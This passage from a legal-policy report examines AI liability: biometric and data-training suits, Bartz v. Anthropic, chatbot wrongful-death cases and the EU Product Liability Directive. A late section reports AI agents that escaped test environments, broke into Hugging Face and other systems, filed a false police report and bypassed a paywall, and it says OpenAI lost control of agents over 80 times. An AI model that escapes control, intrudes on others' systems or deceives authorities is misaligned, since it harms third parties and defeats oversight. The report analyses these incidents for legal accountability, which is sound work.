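If other judges adopt Illston's test, the Illinois narrators will not have to prove that Google ever identified them. In one respect, the test may fit their case better than Delgado's, because published audiobooks are labeled with the narrator's name. But the test would cover almost any labeled recording if a judge applied it broadly enough, which may be why Illston left the boundary open. It also gives companies a useful incentive to separate voice recordings from accounts, which can reduce their liability and makes the recordings less dangerous if they leak.

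Consent remains a strong defense against claims by a company's own users. In September 2026, Meta defeated a California suit because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorized the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). The narrators have not consented by using a product, though their contracts with publishers could become relevant.

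Claims are much simpler when the product is meant to recognize speakers. Amazon's Voice ID does this for its assistant Alexa, and a potential class in Illinois includes nearly 1.2 million people, according to Legal Newsline's *Amazon Alexa*. If each person recovered once, their claims would total between $1.2 billion and $6 billion. In 2023, Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, settled voiceprint claims by 330 warehouse workers for $300,000, or about $900 each.

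### Posts on Facebook and Instagram

European claims over training have concentrated on Meta, which began training AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU in May 2025. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, but the court refused on May 23. It held that Meta did not need users' consent, because the GDPR also allows a company to use personal data for a legitimate interest unless people's own interests outweigh it. The court found that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, and that users could make them private or object before training started.

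The Cologne ruling came in urgent proceedings, after a brief examination, and does not bind other courts. It is still a serious obstacle to damages claims, because Article 82 requires an infringement. If Meta was entitled to train on the posts, a user cannot recover damages under that article for her distress about the training.

SOMI, the Dutch foundation whose case against X the Berlin court dismissed because users' claims differed too much, sued Meta in Germany in February 2026. It wants damages for German users and better safeguards for people whose data Meta used in training, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026). SOMI also challenges what it calls the addictive design of Meta's chatbot, a separate question that may make the case harder to manage.

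When Meta was about to start training AI, noyb threatened a collective action and published a rough calculation that Meta would owe €200 billion if each of about 400 million European users had suffered €500 in non-material damage. That is more than Meta's turnover in 2024, while the maximum GDPR fine would have been about $6.6 billion. noyb's register of collective actions now lists only an injunction over AI training, with the status "Planned" and no filing date.

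The calculation assumes that every user claims and that every court accepts the €500 figure. At the €100 that the German Federal Court suggested for a leak, the total would be €40 billion. If only 1 percent of users joined at that rate, it would be €400 million. A company as rich as Meta could treat that as a cost of doing business, particularly after discounting it for the chance that the Cologne judges were right.

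### What harm does training do?

Loss of control is the most promising kind of damage for a mass claim, but it fits training less well than a leak, because Meta already held the posts and anyone could read them. The user's best argument is that she could previously delete a post and be rid of it, whereas deleting it now does not remove what the model has learned from it. That is a real change if the model has memorized the post, but if the post only shifted the model's parameters very slightly, there may be nothing left for her to control.

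Whether a model contains personal data therefore matters in Europe too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the view that trained models are always anonymous. A regulator must consider how likely it is that someone could extract people's data from the model's parameters or by questioning the model. Like Illston's test, this covers what is possible as well as what anyone has done. But the answer may differ from person to person, because models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data.

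Distress over the use of data for AI training is as hard to prove for a whole group as distress over a leak. A financial claim would avoid this problem, but the sums might be tiny if a court valued the data at its market price. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, which is less than a dollar for each of Reddit's roughly 73 million daily users.

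Smaller groups probably have the strongest claims. Someone who objected in time and whose posts Meta used anyway can show a clear infringement, and by objecting she has already shown that she cared. Someone whose medical history was posted by a friend can also show a clear infringement, since she neither published it nor had an easy way to object. These groups are more uniform than Meta's users as a whole, which would help with the similarity requirement, but they may be too small to interest a funder.

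The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would make general claims over training even harder. It would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless people's interests outweigh theirs or another law requires consent. Developers would have to keep the data they use to a minimum, tell people about it and give them an unconditional right to object. A further exception would cover sensitive data that remains in a training set despite a developer's attempts to exclude it, if removing it would take disproportionate effort and the developer stops it from appearing in the output.

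The package would therefore change the law so that developers would seldom commit an infringement by training without consent, but clearly would if they ignored an objection. They would then have a financial reason to build objection systems that work, and little reason to ask for consent first. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both agree to the proposal, and either may change these provisions.

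### Bartz v. Anthropic

Claims over voices and posts have not yet produced any payments for training, but a copyright suit has led to a very large payment. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had used to develop its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered each of these acts separately.

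| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling | What it costs Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bought printed books and scanned them | Fair use | The price of the books and the scanning |
| Trained models on books | Fair use | No damages |
| Downloaded pirated books to build a permanent library | Not fair use | About $3,100 per work in the settlement |

Alsup then certified a class of copyright owners. US copyright law sets damages of at least $750 per work in most cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. With about 482,000 works in the class, Anthropic faced damages of between $362 million and $72 billion, and it settled for $1.5 billion. That is about 2 percent of the maximum, similar to the share Facebook paid in Illinois. The class covered far fewer works than Anthropic had downloaded, partly because many files were duplicates and the class excluded books whose owners had not registered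 the copyright in time.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, but the settlement does not require it to destroy or retrain any model. The settlement covers only Anthropic's conduct up to August 25, 2025, and does not release claims over future training or over what its models produce, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026).

Alsup later left the bench, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Owners had claimed about 91 percent of the works, according to AP (2026), whereas 22 percent of class members filed claims in the Facebook case. Owners had more reason to claim $3,000 than Facebook class members had to claim $345, and the parties had a list of the books. The judge awarded the lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million in fees they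 had requested (Daily Journal, *Anthropic settlement wins final approval; judge reduces lawyers' fee request by $86M*, 2026). Several appeals followed, which may delay payments to authors (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

If a developer can buy and scan a used copy of a book for $20, pirating it costs about 150 times as much once the owner sues. But Anthropic could have trained the same models on the same books without paying the authors anything beyond the purchase price. The settlement therefore gives developers a reason to stop pirating books, but no reason to ask authors for permission to train on them.

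Anthropic could also afford the $1.5 billion settlement. Days before the settlement became public, the company had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so the sum was less than 1 percent of its value. By comparison, Clearview's founders would have given up 23 percent of their company's value.

### What developers have changed

In February 2024, six months before Bartz sued, Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain books by means other than piracy. Alsup found that, for legal reasons, the company had become less enthusiastic about training on pirated books, although it kept the files. This is better evidence for deterrence than the settlement, because it suggests that the prospect of liability affected a decision before anyone had filed a claim. It also shows the limits of deterrence, since the same copyright law had not stopped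 Anthropic from downloading the books in 2021 and 2022.

Some developers now pay for licenses. Universal Music settled its suit against Udio in October 2025 with a deal under which Udio licenses Universal's recordings and builds a new platform with artists who opt in, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of October 26, 2025* (2025). The lawsuit seems to have changed Udio's product as well as what it pays for recordings. By August 2026, two of the three major record companies had settled with Udio and one with Suno, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). Because these three companies own most popular recordings, they can negotiate such terms far more easily than thousands of narrators who each have a claim only over their own voice.

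Developers also license material for reasons other than lawsuits. OpenAI was signing agreements with news organizations before *The New York Times* sued it in December 2023, and a license can provide regular access to new material. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book, half of the $5,000 a technology company would pay to train on the book for three years. That $5,000 is more than Anthropic paid per pirated work. A developer would pay it only if it expected courts to reject the fair use defense, or wanted something that buying a copy does not provide.

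Developers still can't be sure whether training counts as fair use. Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the blog's map listed 138 copyright suits against AI companies. In November 2026, actors, writers' groups and law professors were still filing arguments on both sides of the litigation against OpenAI, according to Law360's *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case*. This uncertainty supports the market for licenses. If higher courts decide that training is fair use, some of that market will probably disappear.

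Regulators have done more than damages claims to secure opt-outs for European users. Meta postponed training AI on their posts in June 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority, after noyb had complained in eleven countries. When Meta went ahead a year later, it had simplified its objection form and told users about it more clearly. The prospect of damages claims may also have influenced Meta, but nobody had yet won one over training.

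Lawsuits have done less to make developers reveal their sources, and may have discouraged disclosure. A company that publishes a list of the recordings it trained on gives narrators the fact that Google and Meta say the narrators' suits lack. Legislators have started to require some disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A federal court upheld a similar California law in 2026 after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, according to AI Law Wiki. Both laws require summaries rather than lists of individual works, so a narrator could learn that a company trained on audiobooks but not whether it used hers.

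## Claims over injuries and intrusions caused by AI systems

A family whose child died after months of talking to a chatbot can sue without a special statute, because US courts have long heard injury claims under the ordinary law of accidents and defective products. The harm is obvious and terrible, whereas suits over training data mostly concern slight or disputed harm to many people. The hard part is showing that the developer is responsible, since the chatbot produced only words and the user acted on them.

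### What a US claimant must show

Claimants usually sue for both negligence and product liability, which are matters of state law. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and an injury that this failure caused. A product liability claim requires a product, a defect in it, and an injury that the defect caused. Product liability is strict in principle, meaning that the claimant doesn't have to prove negligence, but judges in many states decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one would have been worth its cost, which is close to asking whether the company was negligent.

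Product liability law is fairly straightforward to apply when a car's brakes fail and the driver hits a wall, but it isn't clear that a chatbot is a product at all. Judges have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so families of people shot by a teenager who played violent video games could not use product liability against the games' makers. But in 2022 a Florida court accepted that the Lyft ride-hailing app was a product, in a suit by someone who blamed the app for distracting the driver who hit them.

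Defects are also hard to identify, because a language model answers each person differently and may have comforted many users while harming a few. Claimants therefore tend to attack particular features. In a petition filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers blamed ChatGPT's lasting memory of intimate details, human mannerisms, tendency to agree with users, prolonging of conversations and constant availability. A jury can picture ChatGPT without one of these features more easily than judge whether a differently trained model would have given a better answer.

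The user's own act complicates both duty and causation. Under Florida law, people normally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. A developer can also argue that the user's own decision caused the suicide or the attack on someone else. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

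Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. For example, it usually protects Facebook from lawsuits over its users' posts. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer has a weaker claim to this protection, although the developer could argue that the answers derive from users' prompts and other people's writing. So far, developers have relied more on the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

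### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and its stated minimum age was then twelve. He became attached to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone and gave up basketball. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected social media was the cause. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October.

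In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) proceed. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only that those claims could succeed if Garcia proved her allegations.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from ideas its characters expressed. She found a duty under a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risk, partly because Google employees had warned years earlier that people might read too much meaning into such a system's words.

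The defendants replied that their users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts that they cited many cases in which courts had dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, because speech expresses something and she doubted whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a language model generates the words.

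The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this clearly wrong, because words strung together are speech whoever produced them. He also argues that there is no real line between an app's design and its content, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks that the government is not allowed to require. The last argument became weaker a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, though that decision does not settle the matter for chatbots. The objection about design is right for features such as a character's human mannerisms, which are part of what it expresses, but wrong for features such as a daily time limit, which works the same way whatever the characters say.

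Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, which had allegedly built the underlying model and supplied specialized computing. This could strengthen deterrence significantly, because Google can pay an award that would bankrupt a startup. Goldman worries that the same reasoning would make any company that supplies a model liable for whatever others build with it, and that developers would respond by no longer sharing their models.

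No appeals court has reviewed the ruling. Defendants have no automatic right to appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case (the free speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*), and this case ended in a settlement. A January 7, 2026 filing disclosed the settlement, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)).

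The parties did not publish the terms, so other developers learned little about what such a death might cost them. The ruling binds no other court, but it encouraged more suits, as Goldman had predicted.

### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They allege that over several months ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages during that time but nobody intervened.

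OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It replied in November 2025 that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The last point could help either side, because it suggests that the safeguards worked as intended but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. The misuse argument seems weaker, because product liability generally covers foreseeable misuse, and a company can foresee that teenagers will get around warnings.

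Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the lawyers' petition concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases from around California and paused them until another judge took over. OpenAI supported this, but Adam's father opposed it. His case was the oldest, and he had the most to lose from waiting for the others.

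In coordinated cases, unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and must prove its own loss. The families share the expense of investigating OpenAI and arguing the common legal questions. The cost of proving individual harm makes many data claims unprofitable, but it is much less of an obstacle when one claim may be worth millions of dollars.

The coordinated cases are still moving slowly. Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve the lawyers who will lead them until August 2026 (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)), and none appears to have reached a jury. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen more suits in two days of October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private claimants. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech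 Justice Law (2026)).

Some newer claims avoid the problem of the user's own choice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She did not intend to die, so the case resembles an ordinary claim over bad medical advice.

In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and both estates have sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT confirmed his false belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). His mother's estate may have the stronger claim, since OpenAI cannot argue that she misused ChatGPT. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause his estate's case while hers went ahead in state court (Daily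 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

A claimant can also get a quick result from a private suit by asking for a court order instead of money. That same month, a woman sued OpenAI because her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions. The following week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed almost no burden on it.

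### What the companies changed, and when

Both companies have added protections since the first suits, often within days of a suit or an official inquiry.

| When | Safety change | Other events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced suicide prevention resources and protections for children | Garcia sued the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls | Two Texas families sued, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation |
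| August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promised parental controls | The Raines sued the same day |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The FTC questioned seven companies about chatbots and children, and parents testified in the Senate |
| October and November 2025 | Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations | California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators proposed barring minors from them |
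| January 2026 | OpenAI began estimating users' ages in order to restrict what minors see | Seven more suits had followed in November |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT | The San Francisco court coordinated the suits |

*In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, an Associated Press report carried by AM 590 The Answer, notes that Character Technologies announced new safety features in October 2024, on the same day it was sued. A company cannot design such features in a day, so it must have prepared at least some of them beforehand. It may have expected the suit or the press coverage, or it may have planned the changes anyway and brought the announcement forward.

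Barring minors from open-ended conversations was probably the most expensive change, because it took away their main use of the product. It came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but only weeks after the FTC's inquiry and the California law. That timing fits pressure from regulators at least as well as fear of damages.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is even harder to interpret. OpenAI first removed the model on August 7, 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored it within days because users complained. The lawsuits may have helped overcome this commercial pressure to keep the model available, but by February few people were still using it.

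Meta's example suggests that damages claims are not always needed to bring about such changes. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, two months after Reuters reported on its internal rules for chatbots' conversations with children, and apparently without facing a wrongful death suit over the characters. But the lawsuits also added to publicity and political pressure. When Garcia (2025) testified to a Senate committee, she attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss. The dates are therefore fair evidence that exposing these deaths sped up the changes, but they don't show how much the prospect of damages contributed, as opposed to publicity and politics.

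They also don't show how much safer users became. Most of the changes protect minors, but three of the five people whose deaths appear in the petition were adults.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon find it easier to bring these claims. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products. It also treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European claimants will not need to win that argument, as Garcia did. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

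A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider whether it can keep learning after release. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise later from software under their control, including defects that a missing safety update would have fixed.

The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to establish. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, though only what is necessary and proportionate. As Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains, courts must presume a defect in three situations: the company refuses to disclose evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the product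 obviously malfunctions in normal use.

Courts must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only needs to show that a defect or causal link is likely. Companies can rebut all these presumptions.

Suppose a man develops psychosis after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that endorsed his delusions. If the developer ignores an order to hand over its safety tests, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. If psychosis is a typical result of such a defect, the court also presumes that the chatbot caused it. The developer could then rebut that second presumption with medical records showing that he was ill before he first used the chatbot. A developer therefore benefits from keeping good records of thorough testing and gains little by hiding a failure to test.

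The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Distress that falls short of a medical condition and follows from no covered harm |
| Medically recognized psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to property, apart from the product itself | Property used only for professional purposes |
| Destruction or corruption of personal files | Data used for professional purposes |
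| | Privacy violations and discrimination by themselves |

The new EU Product Liability Directive removes the €500 threshold for claims and the cap on liability (*EU Product Liability Directive 101*). Someone whose only harm is losing control of her data still has to rely on Article 82 of the GDPR, and someone who makes a ruinous investment on a chatbot's advice may have no claim under either law.

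How the directive will apply to bad advice is also uncertain, because information is not a product under its preamble. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the Court held that this error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could cite this case if its model recommended the wrong dose of a drug. The claimant's best answer would be that the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, while the software generated the dose, so the error is a fault in how the product works. That answer seems right, but a court will have to decide the question.

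Injured people can also combine their claims. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on collective actions cover product safety, and that an AI system's logs and training data contain much of the evidence against its developer. However, personal injuries vary more than data leaks, so the courts that dismissed privacy actions because users' claims differed would probably object to collective injury claims too.

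In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion to the EU's product liability rules. It would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on a developer's fault, including claims over harms that the product liability rules exclude, such as discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims now depend on each country's ordinary law.

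### Agents that entered other organizations' systems

In 2026 AI systems began to cause harm without a user acting on their words. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with this incident and lists several others: agents from OpenAI or Anthropic tried to hack a university library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

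The fund and three other nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed the complaint in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They seek an injunction rather than damages. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into such systems (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)).

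California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private claimants can use it to obtain injunctions and refunds but not damages. The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta call five practices unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)). They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community's health or safety.

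Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk that AI's future will go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. If so, the prospect of paying damages cannot fully deter the company, which is a good reason to seek an injunction instead.

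The nonprofits face serious obstacles. They must show that they lost money or property because of the practices. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organization can count staff time it diverted to counter a practice. It cannot count the cost of the lawsuit. The nonprofits must also identify laws that the companies are breaking. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and no law appears to forbid building superintelligence in general.

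The nuisance argument has a partial precedent in California, where courts held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint they knew to be dangerous. But that paint was already in people's homes, while much of what the nonprofits fear has not happened yet. California judges can also decline to decide complex policy questions under the Unfair Competition Law. An order to stop building more capable systems would require a judge to define and measure capability and to supervise five companies' research, while their competitors continued their own.

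Florida's attorney general asked in September for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and a judge has yet to rule on the request, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Agreeing among themselves to slow down would not free the companies from lawsuits, since another complaint accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of having illegally agreed to do so.

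### Who could claim damages for an intrusion?

The most obvious claimants are the organizations whose systems the agents entered. This table lists estimates of the losses a court might be able to measure.

| Incident | Possible claimants | Measurable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Investigation and repairs |
| Attempt on a university library | The university | Little, if the attempt failed |
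| Access to an Australian health database | The government, and patients if the agent obtained their records | Investigation, and perhaps distress |
| False report to the Philadelphia police | The city, and anyone the report wrongly implicated | Officers' time, damage to reputation |
| Avoiding a paywall in Georgia | Whoever charges for the data | Perhaps the price of access |

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue if they lost at least $5,000, including what they spent investigating the intrusion. But the act covers intentional access, and a developer can argue that nobody at the company intended its AI agents to break in. Courts have not settled whether an agent's own apparent purpose counts as its developer's intent.

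Negligence requires no intent, and carelessness may be easy to prove. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Showing a loss that the law compensates is harder. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Companies that only lost business while Hugging Face dealt with the break-in could meet the same objection. In 2003 the court had also rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who sent thousands of unwanted emails through its system, because he had not damaged the computers or stopped them from working properly. An agent that only looks around a database does no more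 damage than those emails did.

Europe's new directive would help little. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, which probably excludes a model that escapes during an internal test.

Suppose a break-in cost a platform $2 million to investigate and repair, but also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading and causing $20 billion in harm. The expected harm from spreading was $20 million, ten times what the platform could recover. If isolating the tests properly would have cost $5 million, the developer saved $3 million by not doing it, even if the platform sues and wins. Weil's proposal for punitive damages is meant to make developers pay for such risks as well, but courts do not yet award damages on that basis.

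Public authorities can act without a victim who has suffered a large loss. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the FTC is investigating safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

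## Whether damages or regulators change conduct more

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on November 16, 2026, four days after four nonprofits had sued the company and its main rivals. Both suits rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, but the attorney general is in a much stronger position. Unlike the nonprofits, the state does not have to show that it lost money or property, and it can ask for civil penalties. It could also issue subpoenas before suing, while the nonprofits had to rely largely on what the companies had chosen to publish. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

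Public authorities have obtained the quickest clear changes to AI products, usually by stopping a product or threatening to. But courts have overturned some of their largest fines, Clearview has ignored others, and an authority with sole power to enforce a law can leave it unenforced for years.

### Two biometric laws, two enforcers

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act has much the same rules as BIPA, but only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates the law to 2001, while Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent* dates it to 2009. Texas first sued under the law in February 2022. By then, some companies regarded it as a paper tiger, according to ZwillGen's *Don’t Mess With Texas* (2024).

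The table compares the Illinois class action over Facebook's Tag Suggestions with the two Texas settlements. The amounts per resident are based on populations of 12.7 million in Illinois and 31 million in Texas.

| | Illinois users v. Facebook | Texas v. Meta | Texas v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | 2015, four years after the feature began | February 2022, after the feature had ended | 2022 (two suits) |
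| Time from suit to settlement | Almost five years to the first deal, almost six to final approval | About two and a half years | About three years |
| Amount | $650 million | $1.4 billion over five years | $1.375 billion, including claims over location and browsing data |
| Per resident | $51 | $45 | $44 |
| Who received it | Class members who filed claims, and their lawyers | The state and its outside lawyers | The state and its outside lawyers |
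| Conduct terms | Face recognition off unless users opt in, old templates deleted | Order not to break the law, procedure for clearing new uses | No product changes, according to Google |

Meta paid slightly less per resident in Texas than in Illinois, even though the maximum penalty in Texas was at least five times the Illinois rate. The larger Texas total mostly reflects the state's larger population. Google's payments differed more between the two states. It had paid about $100 million in Illinois over face grouping, or $8 per resident, but its Texas settlement also covered claims unrelated to faces.

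Texas moved faster than the Illinois plaintiffs once it had sued. It did not need to certify a class or spend years arguing about standing, and it could learn from the Illinois case. Meta agreed in principle to settle just over a week before trial, as Torralva reported in *The Texas Lawbook*. But the state had waited so long to sue that Meta had already shut the feature down. Google likewise said the claims against it concerned policies it had "long since changed" (*Ken Paxton says Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion*, The Texas Tribune, 2025). The two settlements may have warned other companies, but they did little to change the products the suits were about.

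Google agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle privacy cases, even though an appeals court had held in January 2025 that it lacked sufficient ties to Texas for the state to sue it there over location data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025). The size of the potential penalties may explain why it settled. A million violations at $25,000 each would cost $25 billion, and a 5.5 percent chance of owing that much has an expected cost of $1.375 billion, about what Google paid.

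The Illinois settlement also received closer court scrutiny than the Texas one. In Illinois, Judge Donato refused the first offer, which led to better terms for users. In Texas, the judge approved Meta's settlement on the day the parties filed it, and only the official who had negotiated the deal represented the Texans whose faces Meta had scanned.

One term of that deal matters more for AI than the payment does. Meta can tell the attorney general how it plans to use biometric data, including to train AI, and the state has 30 days to respond. If the state approves or doesn't object, it generally cannot sue Meta over that use unless circumstances change materially or Meta's disclosure was false or misleading. Swift (2024), in *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor*, points out that the attorney general's statements about the settlement did not mention this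 procedure.

Advance review could let Texas stop a harmful use before it starts, which a damages suit cannot do. But the state's silence counts as permission, so an overworked office could lose its right to sue by missing a deadline. No private plaintiff could then sue under the Texas law, because only the state can enforce it.

The law may still have had some effect before Texas enforced it. In January 2018, Google released a feature that matched people's selfies with museum portraits, but withheld it in Illinois and Texas. In May 2022, three months after Texas sued, Meta switched off avatars and face filters in both states. It said neither law covered them but it wanted to avoid litigation. Meta had kept the filters available in Illinois throughout the class action, so the Texas suit seems to have at least partly prompted the change.

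### Finding out what happened

A private plaintiff usually sees a company's documents only after a judge has let the claim proceed. The Illinois narrators may never reach that stage, because they can't show whose recordings the developers used. A regulator can ask for documents before deciding whether to sue.

The FTC sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, as Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also plans to make executives testify.

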